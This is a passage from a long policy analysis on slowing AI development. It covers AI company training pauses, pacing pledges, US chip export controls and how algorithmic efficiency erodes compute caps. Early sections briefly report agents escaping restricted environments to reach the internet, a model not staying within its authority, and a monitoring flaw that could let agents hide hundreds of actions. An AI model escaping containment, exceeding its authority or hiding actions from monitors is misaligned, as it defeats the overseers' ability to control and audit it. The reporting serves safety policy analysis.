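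| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to October 1 | A research model gained limited internet access | GPT-6 Astra |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved before its planned October release | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | GPT-6 Astra, then Astra 6.2 by late November |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei | All current models, with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 from November 9 |

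Reinforcement learning has a model practise tasks and rewards it for good results. Pretraining, the most expensive stage, comes earlier and gives the model its basic abilities, so delaying it affects everything a company later builds on that model.

OpenAI used its September pause to test its defences. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found software flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and restricted internet access before it resumed training, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The testers METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a review earlier that year, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but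 they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

People found and repaired dangerous faults during these pauses, which is one thing a slowdown is meant to allow. But the pauses are doubtful examples of a resisted temptation as AI Impacts defines it. Agents that escape from OpenAI's computers expose the company to lawsuits, investigations and the loss of its own secrets, so it would have had good reason to stop for 11 days even if it considered only its own interests.

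### Calls to slow down together

On September 12, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking the industry, including Anthropic, to slow down. Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that he wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

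Amodei's plan had three steps. Anthropic would immediately give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on checkpoints tied to capability. A model able to escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before further development. Because an agreement among competitors might look like a cartel, Amodei asked the American government to sponsor it and exempt it from antitrust law. In the last and hardest step, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

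OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised the same access for evaluators. Musk said Amodei was right. Neither statement required anyone to train a model more slowly, and the promise of access proved hard to keep. The blogger thezvi reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

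Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, committed to still less in the White House accord of September 29. They agreed with President Trump to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees on safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its measures might reveal a dangerous model sooner, but they don't limit how fast a company may build one.

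### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic went further in the autumn, when it delayed its next pretraining run to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei announced the delay on November 30 and said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. But six weeks is only 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two Amodei had wanted in September.

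The company also gave up some of its capacity to improve its models' capabilities. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, while its current products stay on sale, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and Amodei concedes that they will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

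Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when training starts. This is fair, but the post also contains the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had told investors about the delay on October 26, in the prospectus for its share listing, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. It also warned them there that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue.

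Investors do not seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Amodei says Anthropic made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months. This is the clearest case of an AI company giving up a commercial advantage, though the evidence is his own account, and Anthropic could use the model itself in the meantime.

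### From pledges to proposed laws

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei still considers a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable". His reason is that authoritarian states might develop the technology first, which is an objection to a unilateral halt. thezvi complains that Amodei has never said whether he would want a halt that everyone joined.

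Amodei would instead restrict how companies use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. Amodei wants a law that would require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would also let regulators block the training of models whose capabilities had advanced faster than their safety. He describes Anthropic's measures as experiments and argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

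In November, OpenAI proposed a way to measure the pace of AI progress. It published figures on how quickly its pretraining had improved at predicting text and asked other companies to do the same (thezvi, *AI #196*). Lawmakers have also begun to respond. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and a revised bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would set minimum federal rules. In late November these were still proposals, and each company could still end its own pause whenever it liked.

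## What export controls on chips have done

Since October 2022, the American government has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China. This is an export control, a government ban or licence requirement on selling listed goods or know-how to listed countries or buyers. Unlike the AI companies' pauses, it binds firms that would rather keep selling, so it is a good test of whether a government can restrict computing against strong commercial pressure.

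Export controls on chips are a poorer test of whether delay makes AI safer, because they were never meant to slow AI everywhere. Shortly before the first rule, Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. A policy can preserve such a lead without slowing AI as a whole.

### Chips and the machines that make them

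One set of controls covers finished chips and is meant to keep Chinese companies, and through them the Chinese armed forces, from buying the computing power needed to train and run advanced AI. The other covers the machines, parts and expertise that chip factories need, and is meant to keep China from making equivalent chips itself.

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking machines are each weaker without the other. If the United States banned chip sales but let Chinese fabs buy any machine they wanted, those fabs would have a captive market and the equipment to supply it. If it banned only the machines, Chinese AI companies could keep importing chips. Some people would accept a ban on only the machines, because Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to pay for the development of local ones.

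The United States applies its export controls to factories abroad by claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology or software. It can therefore forbid TSMC, a Taiwanese company, from making certain chips for a Chinese customer. It has relied more on persuasion to limit exports of lithography machines, and the Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own limits in 2023.

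### Rules and reversals

| Date | Finished chips | Machines, memory and manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips going to China | Licences for machines, and for Americans who support advanced Chinese fabs |
| October 2023 | A stricter performance limit, more countries, and Chinese companies' branches abroad | More types of machine |
| December 2024 | Little change | High-bandwidth memory, 24 types of machine, and 140 more organisations on a trade blacklist |
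| January 2025 | The diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | Checks by fabs on who designed an advanced chip |
| April to July 2025 | A halt to H20 sales in April and its reversal in July; the end of the diffusion rule in May | A halt to sales of design software in May and its reversal in July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | No change |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad, and licences for five more countries | Stricter checks by fabs and packaging firms |

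The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and administers these rules. The first covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some manufacturing equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). National Law Review reported that the bureau tightened the limits a year later in separate rules for chips and manufacturing equipment. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then added the memory that AI chips need. This rule still allowed limited exports to less advanced fabs under strict conditions, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

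The diffusion rule would have applied to the whole world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that it was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries that accepted security conditions buy large clusters of chips. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it. The Trump administration announced days before that deadline that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments.

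The Trump administration changed its policy on chip sales to China more than once. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, it stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, a much stronger chip, with the American government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the H200 roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, which Nvidia still could not sell to China.

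The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on January 15. A seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. For each product, the seller may ship China at most half as many units as it ships to American customers, so China could receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply. That is a large share for a policy meant to preserve a lead, although American buyers had largely moved on to newer chips.

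As of December 2026, Nvidia's most advanced chips remain off limits to China, though officials can still license exports of the H200. A rule that took effect on November 19 also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The same rule formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The chip controls are hard to judge as a single policy because they have kept changing over four years, and hardly any version lasted long enough to have its full effect.

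### Chips that fit just under the limits

The main limit is based on a chip's total processing performance, which is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800.

| Chip | Score | The limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|
| A800 (Nvidia, 2022) | 4,992 | 600 gigabytes a second of traffic with other chips; it has 400 |
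| H800 (Nvidia, 2023) | About 15,800 | The same limit; it also has 400 |
| H20 (Nvidia, 2024) | 2,368 | A score of 2,400 |
| H200 (Nvidia, 2024) | About 15,800 | A score of 21,000, adopted in 2026 |
| MI325X (AMD, 2024) | About 20,900 | The same limit of 21,000 |

The 2022 US rule required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the H800, which had slower data exchange but almost the same processing power as the original chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia could legally sell it these chips until October 2023, when the US government dropped the data-exchange test.

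Nvidia then designed the H20 to score 1.3 per cent below the new limit. This time, complying cut processing power sharply, to about 15 per cent of the H100's. But the limit did not cover memory speed, and Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which helps when running a finished model. In 2026, the government set the limit to fit existing chips. The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips it allows, and the MI325X scores 99.6 per cent of the maximum.

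Companies will design chips around any published threshold, so a regulator has to measure the chip properties that contribute to the danger and update the measure as uses change. The difference between the H800 and the H20 suggests that a better-chosen threshold can still force a seller to give up most of a chip's value for training.

### Chips sold

Chips approved for export do not always reach their buyers. Citing figures released by a congressional committee, Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reports that the administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But in July an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

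By then, China was doing most of the restricting. Ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy H200s but held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026). Chinese officials wanted to build up local chipmakers. They reportedly also feared hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States so that the US government could collect its 25 per cent. When deliveries began in August, each buyer had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

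Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter to October 25, and in November it said it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips would cost $12 billion even at $20,000 each, five times the quarter's sales, and very few had arrived before July. Either the number in Hong Kong is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those sales. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 of the chips each.

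Few H200s reached Chinese data centres, but American controls deserve little of the credit for that, since Washington had agreed to sell far more.

### Chips smuggled and rented

Smugglers have supplied China with chips that the US government would not license. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated from indirect evidence that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about it. The Financial Times traced about $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that entered China in the three months after the US government stopped H20 sales there.

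Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long played down the smuggling of its chips into China. But on December 3, 2026, he told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into the country, while maintaining that the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Enforcement has been slow. The government began investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, in 2024 on suspicion that it had passed chips to China, which the company denies. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, until November 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*.

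Renting AI chips in data centres abroad was easier for Chinese customers than smuggling them, and for years it appeared to be legal. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve these customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The bureau had once advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. The bureau now says that supplying chips for such rentals has been illegal since 2023, but Morrison Foerster considers that claim contestable.

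The November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the limits on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers need a licence if a data centre will provide Chinese companies with a total score of more than 12 million, which equals about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days to get a licence.

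If a developer again uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, 750 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. This is more than twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but the same chips would need over a year to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵. The rule should therefore prevent a Chinese developer from renting enough chips in one place to train a leading model, while leaving room for many smaller models. It also exempts systems that recommend products and posts, so regulators will have to make sure that customers claiming this exemption are not training something else.

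### What China makes for itself

China's output of AI chips is a commercial and state secret, and estimates differ by a factor of four. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 that year. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, put the figure at about 800,000. The difference may be partly because SemiAnalysis included chips assembled from parts that TSMC had made before anyone discovered that an intermediary was passing them to Huawei. Those parts are not evidence of what Chinese fabs can make.

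China's main chipmaker, SMIC, surprised many observers in 2023 by making a fairly advanced phone processor for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines. It used older lithography machines and repeated some steps, which costs more and spoils more chips. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that nearly 40 per cent of Huawei's newest AI chips were usable, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent. A chipmaker with a 40 per cent yield needs 50 per cent more silicon wafers to make the same number of usable chips as it would with a 60 per cent yield.

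The supply of high-bandwidth memory may limit Huawei's output of AI chips more than the supply of processors does. Each Ascend 910C chip needs eight stacks of the memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 rule restricted exports, enough for about 1.6 million chips. It expected China's leading memory company to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C that year, so it would have to draw heavily on the stockpile. The memory controls could therefore take two years or more to have much effect, and a government that judged them by the first year's output would think they had failed.

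The controls on machines have also left a large trade legal. Chinese buyers spent $49.6 billion on chip-making equipment in 2024, according to SEMI, which was 35 per cent more than the year before and about 42 per cent of the world total. Much of the equipment was for making older kinds of chip, and fabs also bought early because they expected tighter rules.

Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei could increase their output quickly and still lose world share, because Nvidia's chips are improving and TSMC's capacity is expanding at the same time. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, estimated in late 2025 that the combined processing power of Huawei's new AI chips would equal 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. McGuire favours strict controls, and the figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

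### A tenfold shortage and a seven-month gap

A shortage of compute can be converted into a delay. Suppose the largest training runs use five times as much compute each year, which is close to the growth between 2012 and 2020, and Chinese developers have a tenth as much as American ones. If all else is equal, they reach today's American level after *t* years, where 5ᵗ = 10:

*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months

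Nobody knows how large China's chip shortage is. In 2025, Epoch AI compiled a list of large AI clusters, covering perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and found 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The chip counts that Koopmanschap and Barten use suggest a wider range for the gap between the two countries, because some of the 3.36 million unattributed chips may be in China. The table compares China's 1.12 million chips, with and without the unattributed ones, to the 15.7 million held by named companies, which stand in for the American total.

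| How the shortage is measured | Size of the shortage | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 10-fold | 17 months |
| Known clusters, 2025 | 5-fold | 12 months |
| Chips by owner, with no unattributed chips in China | 14-fold | 20 months |
| Chips by owner, with all unattributed chips in China | 3.5-fold | 9 months |

The measured gap between models is shorter than any of these. Epoch AI compared the dates when American and Chinese models first reached the same score on its capabilities index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of four to 14 months. At fivefold annual growth, a seven-month lag corresponds to only a 2.6-fold shortage.

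The gap looks even smaller by other measures. On a website where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Users may not notice differences that matter in research or hacking, so Chinese models could still be many months behind in the capabilities people fear.

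Chinese developers may have needed less compute for the same result. If they got four times as much from each operation, a tenfold shortage of compute would have the same effect as a 2.5-fold one, a lag of about seven months. DeepSeek found ways to train with fewer and slower chips. But it published many of its methods, so its efficiency narrows the gap only as long as American companies don't adopt them.

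Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, gives that developer some of the benefit of compute that another company paid for. It is harder for the leading developer to use this method in return. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. If Chinese developers keep up largely through distillation, they can follow closely but would find it harder to take the lead, and slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too.

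Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips also reduce the shortage, and counts of chips inside China leave out those rented abroad. If a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute doubled it by renting abroad, its expected lag would fall from 17 months to 12. It could also devote a larger share of its compute to one training run, leaving less for experiments or serving customers. The controls would then limit how widely China uses AI more than how capable its best model is, and the gap between the best models would understate the controls' effect.

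### Did the controls buy time or speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Supporters of the controls can cite the experience of DeepSeek, one of the Chinese companies they were meant to hold back. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but returned to Nvidia's for training after persistent technical problems. These accounts suggest that the chip shortage was real and that Chinese substitutes were poor.

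Huang and other critics reply that the controls created Nvidia's competition. He said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Chinese AI companies that once ignored Huawei's chips now write software for them and report faults in them, which helps Huawei improve. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American controls and found signs that the targeted Chinese companies turned to domestic innovation and to suppliers outside the United States.

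However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for semiconductors in 2014 and adopted ambitious self-sufficiency targets the following year. Its reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that it would have pursued these aims whatever the United States sold. Critics of the controls can answer that Chinese officials learned from four years of changing rules not to depend on American suppliers, and that a late offer of chips could not change their minds. The H200 episode is therefore consistent with both explanations, but it is evidence against the hope that renewed sales would quickly reverse China's shift away from American chips.

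Both claims can also be true at different times. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would get 100 units of new compute in the first year, growing by 50 per cent a year. With controls they would get only 20 units, from local factories, but the protected market would let that output double every year. They would still get less new compute with controls in the sixth year (640 units instead of 759), but more in the seventh (1,280 instead of 1,139), and by the end of the eighth they would have received more in total. Controls like these would help if a danger were expected within five years, but would make things worse if it were expected in fifteen.

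The result depends mostly on the controls on chipmaking machines. If they hold the growth of Chinese output to 50 per cent a year, China never catches up with the supply it would otherwise have had. A government that wants to gain time should therefore worry more about weak limits on machines and memory than about the exact performance score at which it restricts chips.

Testing whether the controls mainly delayed Chinese developers or sped up domestic substitution would require measuring the total compute available to those developers, including what they rent and smuggle. Both sides often cite the domestic share of the market, but that can rise to 100 per cent simply because imports have stopped. If the controls mainly caused delay, total compute should stay well below what Chinese companies were willing to pay for, and yields and memory output should improve slowly. If they mainly sped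 up substitution, Chinese firms should have advanced much faster after 2022 in the products the rules cover than in comparable ones that foreign firms could still sell freely. These comparisons are difficult because China subsidises both kinds of product and conceals its output.

### The Cold War precedent

Western governments ran a similar policy against the Soviet bloc for more than 40 years. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including the United States, Japan and most of NATO. Members agreed on lists of military and industrial goods, including computers, that none would sell to communist countries without the others' approval.

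The Soviet Union responded to export controls as China does now, by smuggling, copying and finding substitutes. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold it advanced milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. Soviet engineers also based a family of computers on IBM's System/360. Copying saved design work, but it meant building machines that IBM had already replaced, and Soviet computing stayed years behind. It is uncertain how much of that lag CoCom's controls caused, because central planning also gave Soviet factories little reason to innovate.

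CoCom's export controls also hurt its own members. A panel of the American National Academies estimated that the United States lost about $9 billion and 188,000 jobs to export controls in 1985. CoCom nevertheless lasted until 1994, which is good evidence that governments can keep up a targeted restriction for decades when they fear the same adversary. The United States now has a harder task, because China is a far larger customer than the Soviet Union ever was and the allies have no comparable committee for agreeing on what they will all refuse to sell.

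### What suppliers lost, and how they fought back

The controls have cost American suppliers money, though in the best years they lost less than they had feared. The New York Fed study estimated that the announcement of new controls cut the market value of affected suppliers by about 2.5 per cent on average, or $130 billion in total. It also found that these companies later had lower revenue and fewer employees. In 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for unsold H20 chips and commitments to make more, after the government stopped their export.

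Nvidia could sell almost everything it made to other buyers. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November 2026 rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because the company had such a large backlog of orders for its newest chips. If she was right, the AI boom has made these controls cost the seller unusually little. They would be much harder to sustain in a slump, when losing Chinese orders would leave factory capacity unused.

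The controls cost little, but companies still lobbied hard against them, as one would expect when the costs fall on a few rich companies. Huang spent months pressing for permission to sell in China before Trump approved the H200. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who say that Kessler, whose bureau enforces the controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the bureau, wrote the November rule on rentals, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

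The incentives that supposedly doom a general slowdown have also worked against the narrower one imposed by chip controls, through redesigned chips, smuggling, rentals and pressure on officials. These incentives repeatedly weakened the controls and nearly reversed them for a time in 2026, but did not end them. Chinese developers have been short of the best chips for most of the period, so a targeted restriction on a very valuable product has proved feasible, even though it was partly evaded.

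Export controls on chips have probably done little to slow AI worldwide. When TSMC's factories are full, a chip that Nvidia cannot sell in China goes to a data centre somewhere else, most often an American one. The January 2026 rule even requires exporters to show that Chinese orders will not take capacity from American customers. The limits on chipmaking machines do reduce the world's output somewhat, since Chinese fabs make fewer advanced chips than they otherwise would. A government that wanted to slow AI everywhere would also have to limit production at TSMC, which none of the American rules since 2022 has done.

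## Whether limits on computing power survive better algorithms

Chinese developers made up for part of their chip shortage with more efficient training. Developers could respond to a cap on training compute in the same way, because it limits how many operations they use but not how much they achieve with each one. As algorithmic efficiency improves, developers need less compute to reach a given level of AI performance, so an unchanged cap gradually allows the models that governments adopted it to stop.

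### How a fixed cap weakens

Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years, a training run at a cap of *C* achieves what would have taken *C* × *r*ᵗ of computing power at the start. Researchers call *C* × *r*ᵗ the run's effective compute.

If the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then after three years developers can legally train a model that would have taken 27 times as much computing power at the start, or about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the multiplier is 216, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

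Governments could lower the cap every year to cancel these gains. After three years, it would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP at the slower rate and 4.6 × 10²² at the faster one. A developer that trains for 90 days and uses 40 per cent of its chips' capacity needs about 3,200 H100s to reach the original cap, 120 to reach the cap lowered at the slower rate, and 15 to reach the one lowered at the faster rate. Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so regulators would soon have to monitor the small computers they had hoped to leave unmonitored. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that monitoring has to expand over time or cover a lot of compute from the start.

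### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Early measurements came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times less compute than in 2012 to match the image classifier AlexNet, which means efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Language models seem to have improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations to separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency nearly tripled each year. This estimate covers only pretraining. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to overall progress than better algorithms did.

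A year later, a partly different team found a gain of about six times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then needed to know how much capability a developer gains from compute alone. For this they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same training methods. On average, each unit of the natural logarithm of compute added 0.168 to a model's capability. The best models were also gaining 0.297 a year that extra compute did not explain, so the yearly saving in compute was

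e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 5.9

The result depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The first two generations give yearly gains of a factor of 5 and a factor of 4, and the third gives a factor of 20, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Allowing for statistical error as well, they estimate a yearly gain of between a factor of 1, meaning no gain, and a factor of 50.

Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). For each level of performance, he looked for models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his own weights was 57-fold. Individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold. His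 overall guess is 20-fold per year, with a range of 2 to 200.

| Study | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching a 2012 image classifier | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining of language models | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability of leading models, after allowing for compute | About 6 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with a level somebody has already reached | 16 to 60 times |

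### Why the estimates differ

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows that a result is possible and can distil the model that achieved it first. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. Such figures usually leave out the compute somebody else spent on the original. Unlike the 2024 study, the estimate of 16 to 60 also includes gains from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason at length.

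Some of the recent gains may be illusory. Developers increasingly train their models for the tests researchers use, and older models could not have been trained for newer tests. One critic objected that Scher's result depended on a few inefficient models, which made their successors look efficient. When Scher removed the two models the critic had named, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic still thought the method unreliable but disagreed less about the near future, predicting that the compute needed for one recent level of performance would fall about 13-fold in the following year.

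The lower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. One economist argued that correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, who worked on the study, calls the objection potentially devastating. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he guesses that the true gain is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold.

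The highest rates would not apply fully under a worldwide cap that everybody obeyed. Developers could quickly find ways to match pre-cap models with less computing power, but they would have no stronger models to copy. New capabilities would have to come from progress at the frontier, so the estimates of three and six are better guides. A cap in a single country would be much weaker, because its developers could learn from stronger models abroad.

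### Algorithms that need scale

All these rates come from years in which developers kept using more compute. If better algorithms depend on that growth, a cap on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared old and new methods by training small language models with them. Most of the individual improvements they tried saved less than half the compute, and the improvements together saved less than nine-tenths. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage grew as the models improved. The older design needed about eight times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one.

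When Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3 times a year. A developer that never increased its compute would have seen very little of the leading companies' progress.

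They conclude that limits on compute "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress", partly because an algorithm that helps only at large scale shows little benefit in a small experiment. But their experiments were very small, and Epoch AI objects that the results depend on extending the trends by about five orders of magnitude. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would also allow far larger experiments than a cap of 10¹⁶.

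A newer experiment also found slow progress at a fixed scale, but most of that progress came from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined training methods and public data sets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Efficiency improved by 1.57 times a year. Over the whole period, better data alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for better models. Much of the gain from data came from choosing better parts of the public web, and developers can do only so much of that. But automated researchers might be good at testing one selection after another. Patel and Han also left out data written by experts or generated by AI, so progress at a fixed scale could be faster than they measured.

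### Can researchers replace experiments?

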